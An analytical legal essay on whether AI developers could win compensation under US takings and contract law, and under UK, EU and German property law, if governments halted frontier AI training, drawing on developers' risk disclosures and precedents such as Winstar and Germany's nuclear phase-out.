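In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, warned that AI could end humanity, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licences. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

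The best evidence that a developer's founder foresaw a halt is Elon Musk's signature on *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing. It would be hard for him to claim that he had never considered a moratorium, although he could argue that governments ignored the letter.

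In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. A government could argue that people who invested before then knew Anthropic might have to stop. But Anthropic would have decided for itself when to stop and resume, so the promise is weak evidence that they expected a national ban.

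### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic came closer to endorsing a halt in June 2026, when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in a post quoted in *akash s shortform*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Yeni Şafak reported that by October, Altman and Musk had also expressed support for a coordinated slowdown.

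These calls had conditions. thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a commitment to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. This helps the government in one respect, because a company that says it can slow down only if everyone else does has explained why a law might be necessary and should not be surprised if Congress passes one. But Amodei's essay proposed a slower way to build frontier models, so it does not show that he expected a permanent ban on them.

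### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 filing of 26 October is the most useful document for a government lawyer, because a company that leaves a major risk out of a share prospectus can be liable to the people who buy its shares. The filing has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in its rival SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic acknowledged concerns within the company that advanced AI without proper safeguards could endanger humanity. It also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses". Athrappully reports that the nonprofits cite the warning in Anthropic's 10 November filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

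The passages that reporters have quoted do not mention a statutory ban or moratorium. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the closest one, which concerns regulation that Anthropic itself supports. The company warned that such measures could "affect how and when we develop or release new models", but did not say that they could affect whether it develops them at all.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it might discover a capability only after release and then have "to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". This resembles a product recall. The warning would help a government defend an order to take one dangerous model off the market, but would be of little use in defending the withdrawal of every model above a threshold.

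Two other warnings are weaker evidence than they appear. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might face "disproportionate regulatory action", but that warning concerns retaliation for the company's political activity and public positions, not a general halt. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve security, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue. Investors therefore knew that training could stop for weeks, but a ban could stop it for years.

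Commentators differ on whether the filing covers a government takeover. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the filing's political risks, while Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, says Anthropic may have left out the risk of seizure. This disagreement should not affect a claim over a halt, because a halt would leave the company with its owners.

### Does expecting regulation mean expecting a ban?

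The government's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer knew that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe.
2. It knew that the government might respond by restricting development.
3. It invested anyway.
4. It therefore could not reasonably expect to keep developing frontier models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could not credibly deny the first premise. Meta could deny it more credibly, since Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that AI would benefit humanity and questioned the idea that it is too dangerous to spread widely, as Athrappully reports. The third premise is also easy to prove. By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

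The weak step is from the second premise to the conclusion, because "restricting" can mean anything from a safety test to a permanent ban. Drug companies know that regulators may reject a drug, but they do not expect Congress to abolish drug development. Lansing, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's own proposal to Congress would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company that supports such a law expects the government to stop some models and permit others.

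The government's best reply is that developers should expect a response that fits the danger they describe. A company that warns of biased answers can expect a rule about testing, but one that warns of human extinction should expect someone to propose a ban. Developers would answer that they described extinction as a risk of building AI without adequate safeguards. That is reasonable, but less persuasive each time a developer admits that its safeguards have failed.

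On the present evidence, the warnings should count against developers without deciding the case. They make it hard for developers to claim they expected unregulated growth, and they show that a temporary pause was foreseeable from 2023. They are weaker evidence that developers expected a permanent ban. Government promotion of AI could also count in the developers' favour.

### Would courts be punishing candour?

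Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list many events they consider unlikely. If every such warning defeated a takings claim, a company would have to give up its rights against the government to protect its shareholders from fraud. Private companies that publish no prospectus would escape the problem. In a passage of its filing that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic complained that regulators already use its disclosures to justify treating it more strictly than less open competitors.

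Allowing governments to use developers' warnings as a defence to takings claims could seriously harm safety. Regulators need developers to report dangerous capabilities early, but a lawyer who feared this defence would advise them to put less in writing. It would also be strange to compensate Meta for its idle chips but deny Anthropic compensation for identical ones because it had been more honest about the danger.

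A government could avoid most of this unfairness by relying on what any reasonable developer would have known. The main warnings were public, so they would count equally against Anthropic, Meta and a company that had issued none, and a developer would gain little by staying silent. But the Federal Circuit also asks what the owner actually expected, so a company's own statements would still matter. A court could reduce the harm by giving little weight to general risk factors and more to specific plans, such as a board paper showing that directors estimated the chance of a ban and approved the spending anyway.

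The government would object that some of Anthropic's disclosures are very unusual. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who said this is "not an ordinary technology risk". That is true of the extinction warnings, but it does not make the filing's more conventional warnings about regulation any more specific.

### Money spent after a ban was proposed

The strength of a developer's expectations depends on when it committed the money. The ratings below are estimates for investments in frontier training.

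| Date of commitment | What a reasonable developer could foresee | Expectation of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | Some danger and some future regulation | Strong |
| March 2023 to August 2026 | Licensing, or perhaps a pause | Fairly strong |
| From 3 September 2026 | A specific proposal to ban stronger models, still unlikely to pass | Moderate |
| Once a ban is likely to pass | A halt within months | Weak |
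| After enactment, under a charter | Whatever limits the new law allows | Very weak |

The risk became specific earlier for data centres, because Sanders introduced his construction moratorium bill in March 2026. Neither bill should by itself end an owner's expectations, because a single senator could then weaken a whole industry's property rights just by introducing a bill.

Anthropic's new shareholders invested with much more warning than its early backers. The company sold 980 million shares on 19 November at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News. Sanders had announced his bill eleven weeks earlier, on 3 September, and the midterms had improved its prospects about two weeks before the sale. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, which the bill would forbid. On the day trading began, Amodei promised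 to pace development, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

These buyers may also have paid less for their shares because of this risk. Suppose investors put the chance of a halt at 10% and expected a halt to destroy 60% of the company's value. The expected loss is 6%, so a share worth $88.30 without that risk would sell for about $83. A buyer who paid the lower price and then received full compensation for a halt would be compensated twice for the same risk.

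In court, however, the date an investor bought shares should matter little, because the claim normally belongs to the company. If an early investor sells shares to a pension fund in 2026, Anthropic keeps the expectations it had when it bought a chip in 2024. But if it spends the $81.3 billion on new training capacity, it will do so knowing that Congress may soon consider a ban.

When a developer cannot cancel a long-term contract, a court should look at what the developer could foresee when it signed. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable. If Anthropic signed one of these in 2025, it has no choice about a payment due in 2027, so the relevant date is 2025. An extension or optional order made after 3 September 2026 would be a new decision, and a weaker basis for a claim.

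## Does government encouragement of AI investment create a duty to pay?

Developers could answer the argument about their own warnings by pointing out that the federal government kept urging them to build. Federal agencies buy AI, offer public land for data centres and subsidise chip factories, and President Trump has repeatedly promised not to stifle the industry. This encouragement may strengthen a developer's investment-backed expectations, but it rarely obliges the government to pay when the law changes. A developer would have a much stronger claim if the government had agreed by contract to bear the cost of such a change.

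### Encouragement, policy and contract

E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed memorandums of understanding in December 2025 to support the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Such memorandums usually record a shared aim without committing either side to pay the other. They are evidence that the government wanted the companies' help, but not that it promised to keep their business legal.

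A statute is harder to undo than a memorandum, but Congress can repeal it. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Atchison* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts presume a statute sets a policy rather than creating a contract. A company that has taken the deduction therefore has no contractual right to keep using the chips for frontier training.

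A statute can create a debt if its wording is definite enough. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of their losses on new insurance marketplaces. Congress later withheld the money, but in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the government still owed it, about $12 billion. Congress has made no comparable promise to cover AI developers' losses.

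### The savings-and-loan rescues

The leading case on contracts that a new law breaks is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loans (thrifts) were failing because they had to pay savers more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. The federal agency that insured their deposits could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. In 1985 it had $4.55 billion, while closing them all would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998). Regulators therefore persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

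The main incentive was an accounting promise that buyers could count a failed thrift's shortfall as an asset, which regulators called supervisory goodwill. Suppose a healthy thrift with $1.05 billion of assets and $1 billion of debts took over one with $460 million of assets and $500 million of debts. The combined business would have capital (assets minus debts) of only $10 million, or 0.7% of its assets, far below the 3% that regulators required from 1982. Counting the failed thrift's $40 million shortfall as an asset would raise the combined business's capital to $50 million, or 3.2%, enough to meet the requirement. The buyer could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years.

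The policy hid losses and encouraged risky lending, and by 1988 the insurance fund was insolvent by more than $50 billion. In 1989 Congress raised the capital requirements and phased out supervisory goodwill over five years. Many thrifts immediately fell below the new minimum, which allowed regulators to seize them. Three of the companies that had rescued failing thrifts sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. Congress was free to change the rules, but the regulators had contracted to allow the old accounting for decades. One company, Glendale, had taken on a thrift with a shortfall of more than $700 million. Glendale would have been insolvent on the day of the merger without the promised accounting, so Justice Souter thought it would have been irrational for the company to sign without a firm commitment. He compared the regulators to someone who promises that it will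 rain tomorrow, who cannot control the weather but agrees to pay if it stays dry.

The thrifts won far less than they asked for. By 2012 the government had paid $2.28 billion, less than 7% of the $34.34 billion sought in about 125 claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts*. Glendale won about $909 million at trial, but the Federal Circuit overturned that award and in 2004 upheld one of $381 million.

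### Two defences that only a government has

The government's first defence in *Winstar* was the sovereign-acts doctrine, under which it does not owe damages as a contractor for its "public and general" acts as a sovereign. The Court of Claims developed the doctrine in decisions from the 1860s onward, and the Supreme Court first recognised it in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). Horowitz bought silk from the government, which agreed to ship it within a day or two of his instructions. A government embargo on silk freight then delayed the shipment for weeks, the price fell, and his customer refused the silk. The Supreme Court denied him damages. The doctrine aims to leave the government no worse off than a private seller, whom the same embargo would also have delayed.

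The defence failed in *Winstar* because the 1989 law heavily affected the government's own contracts and served its financial interests. Justice Souter added that even a general law would not have excused the government, because both sides knew that banking rules change often and their contracts had put the risk of a change on the government.

The second defence was the unmistakability doctrine, which holds that a government contract surrenders sovereign power only if it says so unmistakably. Justice Souter and three colleagues thought the doctrine did not apply, because the thrifts wanted damages, which Congress could pay and still change the law. Justice Scalia and two others thought it did apply but found the promise clear enough. The two dissenters applied it and found no clear promise. No opinion had a majority for all its reasoning, and only two other justices supported Souter on part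 of his discussion of sovereign acts.

In *Yankee Atomic Electric Company v. The United States*, Judge Clevenger (1997) counted five justices who would apply the unmistakability doctrine even to a claim for damages. The utility had bought uranium enrichment from the government at prices fixed by contract. Congress later charged utilities up to $150 million a year towards cleaning up the enrichment plants, and Yankee Atomic wanted about $3 million back. The Federal Circuit ruled against the utility 2–1. The charge also covered utilities that had bought the government's enriched uranium second-hand, which suggested to the court that Congress was not simply raising the price of its old contracts. The court also held that a fixed price was not an unmistakable promise never to impose such a charge. The dissenting judge replied that about 85% of the money came from the government's own customers.

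The Court of Federal Claims must follow that decision, so a developer would be unwise to rely on a vague clause. The developer would want the contract to require the government to pay if a later law stops the work.

### Oil leases and nuclear waste

Two oil companies recovered money on a simpler theory in *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000). In 1981 they had paid the government about $156 million for leases off North Carolina. The leases bound them to existing law and certain later regulations, but not to every future statute. In 1990 Congress added new conditions that prevented officials from deciding on their exploration plan within the usual 30 days. The Supreme Court held that the government had repudiated the leases and had to return the money, though it did not call the new law unjustified.

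The government then tried to reduce the refund because falling oil and gas prices had made the leases less valuable. In *Marathon Oil Company v. United States*, Judge Newman (2000) rejected this attempt because the Supreme Court had already held that the companies were owed a refund whether or not the leases would have been profitable. Similarly, someone who buys a lottery ticket but never receives it can get the price back without proving that it would have won. The companies recovered almost all of their initial payments, but not their annual rent.

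Different wording can reverse the result. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, regulators required an oil company to prepare for a much larger spill. In *Century Exploration v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit found no breach because the lease bound the company to later regulations made under the main offshore drilling statute, which included the new requirement.

The nuclear-waste contracts show that Congress can also cause a breach by doing nothing. Under a 1982 law, nuclear utilities paid into a federal fund, and the Department of Energy agreed to start collecting their spent fuel in 1998. The department never did, because it had no permanent place to put the fuel. By August 2012 the utilities had brought 81 claims and received $2.1 billion of the $8.6 billion they sought, according to the Congressional Research Service. Payments had passed $10 billion by 2024, and they continue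 to grow because the utilities must keep paying for storage. If a new AI department took fees under contracts that promised a decision by a fixed date, and Congress then refused to fund the department, the government could owe damages for the same reason.

### What has the government promised AI companies?

Leases of federal land could produce the strongest contract claims. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and power plants. A developer that leased one of them under a clause like Mobil's, and paid a large sum in advance, could ask for its money back if Congress then banned construction. If the lease required the developer to obey all future laws, it would probably recover nothing. A ban only on frontier training would be less likely to breach either lease, because the developer could still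 build the data centre and use it for narrower AI.

Purchase contracts promise less, because an agreement to buy a model is not ordinarily a promise that the model will stay legal. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* names seven companies, including SpaceX, Microsoft and Nvidia, that had signed Pentagon AI agreements by May 2026. Civilian agencies can buy AI through the General Services Administration, which in 2025 negotiated access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency for a year. Losing a $1 contract would cause almost no direct loss.

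Chip subsidies and equity stakes are less like a promise about frontier training. In August 2025 the government agreed to convert $8.9 billion of funding for the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10%. The money supports chip production, which would remain legal under a training halt, and buying shares does not commit the government to protect their value. Even if such a deal contained a promise, the promise might be invalid. The Supreme Court found in *Winstar* that the regulators had authority to make their promises, but Huddleston and DeHaven argue that the government's recent equity deals lack clear statutory authority.

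Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), looks more helpful to developers because the president rejected mandatory licensing in it, but section 3(c) only prevents "this section" from being read to authorise a licence requirement. It does not limit Congress or the powers officials hold under other laws. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden's order on AI lasted until Trump's first day back in office.

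No developer could reasonably treat the order as a guarantee. Trump signed it on 2 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need permission in practice, though "licensing" may be too strong a word because OpenAI agreed to the request.

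The order also led to a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models. The administration finished the framework in August but kept its terms private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government promises participants anything in return.

Companies make the commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* stresses that the agreement is not a new law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is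 not legally enforceable.

The accord may even help the government. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The steps were audits and controls, so the signatories did not concede that a ban might follow, but they could hardly claim that the government had promised not to legislate.

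### Is a halt a general law?

A halt like the one in the Sanders bill would probably count as a sovereign act. The compute threshold in the House version, as The Standard describes it, applies whether or not a developer has a federal contract. The government's argument would be stronger than it was in Clevenger's uranium case, where most of the money came from the government's own customers. A $200 million Pentagon agreement equals about 2% of OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, so Congress would plainly not be stopping frontier training to save money on contracts.

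Developers could quote Justice Souter's warning in *Winstar* that Congress can write almost any law in general terms even when it mostly affects the government's contracting partners. All the leading developers have had agreements with the government. But nearly all their losses would be from lost business with private customers and from models they had not yet built, so the effect on federal contracts looks incidental.

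The answer could change if Congress added provisions about particular contracts, such as cancelling data-centre leases on federal land while leaving similar private sites open, or letting agencies keep using a model without paying the agreed price. Either provision would resemble the law in *Centex v. United States* (2005), which retroactively abolished a tax deduction that regulators had used to attract buyers for failing thrifts. That law affected only those rescue deals, and Congress passed it because it thought they cost too much. The Federal Circuit held that it breached the government's implied duty of good faith.

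Congress could avoid breach claims by exempting existing federal contracts from a halt, but this would compromise safety if it let a developer continue frontier training under a Pentagon contract. Paying damages on a few contracts would be better than leaving that gap.

### Damages, compensation and termination clauses

A developer with a federal contract could sue for both breach of contract and a taking, but could recover only once for the same loss. Courts usually decide the contract claim first and often don't reach the takings claim. The Congressional Research Service explains several of the differences in this table.

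| | Breach of contract | Taking |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prove | The government broke a promise | The government took its property |
| Lost profits | Recoverable if the developer can prove them with reasonable certainty | Count only as part of market value |
| Knock-on losses | Sometimes recoverable | Usually excluded |
| Interest before judgment | Usually none | Required by the Constitution |
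| Sovereign-acts defence | Available | Unavailable |

In slow cases, interest can make a takings award much larger than contract damages. Glendale's case ended 15 years after the law that broke its contract. Over that time, compound interest of 4% a year would turn a $1 billion takings award into $1.8 billion, while damages for breach would usually stay at $1 billion. A developer with a clear promise should still prefer the contract claim, which would not have to satisfy *Penn Central*.

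Termination clauses limit what a developer can recover under most purchase contracts. They usually let the government end a contract for its own convenience if it pays for completed work, a profit on that work and the cost of winding down. Suppose an agency agrees to pay $100 million a year for five years for a model that costs the developer $80 million a year to provide, and a halt ends the contract after one year. An ordinary breach claim could include $80 million of lost profit for the remaining four years. Under a termination clause, the developer would receive none of that profit.

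Leaving the clause out of a contract may not help the developer. In *G.L. Christian v. United States* (1963), the Army cancelled a housing project in Louisiana under a contract that had no such clause. The court read the clause into the contract because procurement rules required it, so the contractor could not recover the profits it had expected. Some defence AI deals, including OpenAI's 2025 agreement, fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so their termination terms may differ. Leases and grants also need to be checked separately.

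A termination clause also weakens a takings claim over the contract, because a developer that agreed to it never owned a right to the remaining four years of business. Congress can achieve a similar result by expressly reserving the power to amend agreements made under a statute. Neither provision would normally defeat a takings claim over chips or weights that the developer owned independently of the contract.

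## What protection would firms have in the UK and the EU?

A European court hearing a claim over a halt to frontier AI development would ask whether the owner had borne an unfair share of the burden, not just whether the government had taken the owner's property, as an American court would. It would weigh notice, exemptions and compensation together.

The main rule is Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the UK and all 27 EU members. The article protects companies as well as people. The original 1950 Convention left out property, partly because British and Swedish ministers wanted to stay free to nationalise industries, and states added it by a protocol in 1952. The compromise text does not mention compensation, so the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has had to work out when a state must pay.

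### What counts as a possession?

Article 1 protects what an owner already has. Land, machinery, shares and intellectual property qualify, and so do business licences, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights*. American law gives licences less protection. The trawler company in *American Pelagic* had no property in its federal permits, but the European Court treated an Irish mussel company's fishing authorisation as a possession. A developer that worked under a government charter could therefore bring a claim in Europe that would probably fail in the United States.

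Goodwill, the value of a firm's established relations with its customers, is also a possession. Future income is a possession only if the firm has already earned it or has an enforceable right to it. The two are hard to separate because buyers value goodwill by estimating future profits. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), a gun wholesaler defined its goodwill as the value of its business based on profits. The European Court of Human Rights found that much of this was in effect a claim for future income, and excluded that part.

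The $500 billion developer from the earlier example would have the same problem. The $300 billion for unbuilt models would be excluded at this first step because it is hoped-for income. The $120 billion for models on sale includes some goodwill, but the developer would have to separate that goodwill from forecast revenue, which the gun wholesaler failed to do.

### When must the state pay?

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving an owner of a possession and controlling its use. A third, general rule covers cases that fit neither description. Deprivation usually means the owner loses title, though it can also mean the property has become wholly unusable.

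A state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay compensation. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would usually be disproportionate. The amount can be less than market value if the state is pursuing wider economic or social reform. *Protection of Property and the ECHR* (2017) describes compensation as a requirement in every case of deprivation, but there are rare exceptions. In *Jahn v. Germany* (2005), the court accepted that Germany could take back land without payment after reunification, because the owners had gained it through a hurried law passed by the outgoing East German parliament.

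When the state controls the use of property, compensation is only one factor the court considers, because the owner keeps the property and governments restrict the use of so many things that they could not afford to pay for every loss. The British government made this argument in *Ian Edgar*. The court asks whether the restriction has a proper legal basis, serves the general interest and strikes a fair balance between the public and the owner. A restriction fails if it places an "individual and excessive burden" on the owner.

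A ban on training or selling models would almost certainly count as control of use. Compulsory transfer of chips to the state would be deprivation. An order to delete weights is harder to classify. The developer would call it deprivation because nothing would remain of the asset, but the European Court of Human Rights has treated even the confiscation of smuggled gold coins as control of use, and a government would argue that prohibited weights are similar. The government's argument is weaker for weights that were lawful when the developer made them.

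### Handguns, hunting and cigarette packets

Britain banned handguns in 1997, after a mass shooting at a Scottish primary school. Handguns and related products had made up 30% of sales at the company Ian Edgar. The company received £890,000 for its stock and wanted more for the damage to its business, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected its complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Britain had controlled firearms since 1920 and gradually tightened the rules, so the company could not expect to keep selling any particular type. Most of its trade was unaffected, it still owned its offices and warehouse, and the payment for its stock exceeded what the guns had cost.

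Other dealers depended much more on handguns. In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom*, one gun shop did 90% of its business in handguns, ammunition and accessories, and another business put its lost goodwill at £1,624,000. In *Findlater v. the United Kingdom*, the dealer was paid for his stock but not for the fall in the value of his business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected these complaints too. A firm that earns nearly all its income from frontier models could not assume that this dependence would win its case.

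Unlike the handgun cases, the hunting ban shows what would happen if the government paid nothing. The Hunting Act 2004 outlawed most hunting of wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales, without compensating people whose businesses served the hunts. The challengers lost in the House of Lords in *R (Countryside Alliance and others) v Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2007), where the judges gave great weight to Parliament's long debate on the subject. The European Court of Human Rights (2009) also rejected their complaints. However, owners could still use their land, horses and dogs for other things, while an AI firm would have fewer other uses for a model that nobody may run.

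In *British American Tobacco v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), tobacco companies argued that regulations removing logos and colours from cigarette packets had taken their trade marks. The High Court held that the rules only controlled how the companies used the marks, and that the government owed no compensation. It added that the harm from smoking would have justified paying nothing even if the rules had deprived the companies of their property. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result. A developer could point out that the companies kept their brand names and went on selling cigarettes, whereas withdrawing a model would end its sales. The judgment would be a closer precedent for an order to remove some of a model's capabilities.

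### Billboards and schoolbooks

In *Case of Pannon Plakát Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of companies that owned advertising hoardings beside country roads. Hungary had first ordered the removal only of hoardings that broke specific rules, but from July 2013 it prohibited almost all of them outside built-up areas (Varga 2023). The companies kept the boards and could sell them for parts, and the court accepted that the ban served road safety, but it still found a breach of their property rights. The law had been broadly stable for more than ten years, the companies had only a few months to adapt, and the state offered no compensation.

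The other case, *Könyv-Tár v. Hungary* (2018), concerned schoolbook distributors who lost their customers when the state created a monopoly. The court found a breach partly because the distributors could not rebuild their business outside schoolbooks. A halt would be easier to defend because it would not hand the developers' customers to the state.

Frontier AI falls between the handgun and billboard cases. Developers have had neither the decades of tightening controls that gun dealers faced nor the ten years of stable rules in the billboard case. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and developers had discussed licensing and pauses by 2023. The Strasbourg court expects businesses to watch for new laws. In the Irish mussel case, it thought the company should not have bought new equipment when the rules were about to change. A developer that ordered a data centre after ministers had announced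 a ban would be in a similar position.

A state that loses at the European Court of Human Rights can still pass a similar law. A 2026 Hungarian Act bans roadside advertising outside built-up areas and rules out compensation for removing it, according to CMS's *Hungary adopts sweeping new rules on outdoor advertising*.

### What could the courts do?

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret it compatibly with Convention rights where possible. If they cannot, a higher court may declare the Act incompatible, but it stays in force and the firm gets no money from the declaration. Governments have usually changed the law after such a declaration, but they do not have to. Courts can normally quash regulations made by ministers, so a halt imposed by regulation would be at greater legal risk than one imposed by an Act.

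An owner who loses in the UK courts can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order the UK to pay compensation. But the process is slow. The billboard companies applied in 2014 and won in December 2022, and a frontier model would be worthless after a wait that long.

The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which no longer applies in Britain. Three articles matter here:

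- Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Court of Justice allows legislators to restrict in many ways.
- Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. It expressly requires fair compensation, paid in good time, when someone is deprived of possessions, but lets the law regulate their use in the general interest.
- Article 52 sets the test for restrictions. They must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim.

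The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that fails this test. Companies can rarely challenge EU legislation directly, so a developer would probably have to start in a national court and ask it to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court's closest decision on destroying property favours governments. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), EU rules required Scottish fish farms to destroy stock to stop the spread of disease, and the farms received no compensation. The Court found no breach of the right to property, partly because the owners could continue farming fish. The government would compare model weights to the fish and the developer's remaining business to the farm. A developer would reply that, unlike the farms, it could not replace what it had destroyed, because the halt would also forbid it to train a new model.

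The Charter binds national governments only when they implement EU law. A member state acting alone would have to reconcile its halt with the AI Act, which aims to stop national rules from fragmenting the EU market. It might invoke national security, which remains a national responsibility, but an EU-wide law would be legally safer.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations is the closest European parallel to a halt to frontier AI. The state ended a lawful industry over a danger that experts disputed, after encouraging its owners to invest.

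Germany's nuclear phase-out began with a compromise, a 2002 law that let each reactor generate a fixed remaining amount of electricity before it had to close. Companies could transfer unused amounts between reactors, and the law set no final date. In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within months, the German parliament cancelled the extension and set closing dates for all 17 reactors. Eight lost their right to operate immediately, and the last were to close by the end of 2022.

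E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out law in the Federal Constitutional Court. In December 2016 the court held that the phase-out was mostly lawful. The phase-out was not an expropriation under the German constitution, because the state had not acquired anything from the companies. Parliament also had wide discretion over such a dangerous technology, so it could respond to Fukushima without new evidence that German reactors were unsafe.

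The court then held that the companies had no right to payment for the extra years granted in 2010, because those years came from a political decision and not from the companies' own work or investment. But it found that two other losses needed a remedy. First, the new closing dates meant that RWE and Vattenfall could not produce all the electricity they had been promised in 2002, although their competitors could largely use their own allowances. Second, some companies had spent money on their reactors between October 2010 and March 2011, relying on the extension.

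The court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the problem. Parliament passed a compensation law that year, but in 2020 the court ruled that the law had never validly entered into force and was inadequate.

In 2012 Vattenfall also brought an arbitration claim for about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Germany argued that EU law barred a company from one member state from bringing such a claim against another. The tribunal rejected that objection in 2018 but never decided whether Germany owed anything.

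In March 2021 the government and the companies agreed on payments of about €2.43 billion to end all the disputes.

| Company | Payment | Main loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Electricity it could no longer generate |
| RWE | €880 million | Electricity it could no longer generate |
| EnBW | €80 million | Wasted investment |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Wasted investment |

Vattenfall received about 30% of the sum it had first claimed in the arbitration. The settlement paid RWE and Vattenfall the same rate for lost electricity, €33.22 per megawatt-hour, so the treaty claim apparently did not win Vattenfall a better price, though it may have made the government keener to settle. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

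The German constitution protects property separately from the Convention, so the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. It still suggests which losses from an AI halt might be compensated. General speeches in favour of AI would probably not entitle developers to payment, but a law promising them five more years with an existing model might, if parliament shortened that period after they had spent money relying on it. A legislature should therefore be careful about the exemptions it grants, because withdrawing them later could cost more than refusing them at the start.

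### A frontier ban under the proportionality test

If the UK passed an Act banning the training of frontier models, British judges would ask the four questions from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013): whether the aim was important enough, whether the ban was rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the ban struck a fair balance. An EU court would ask much the same questions under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

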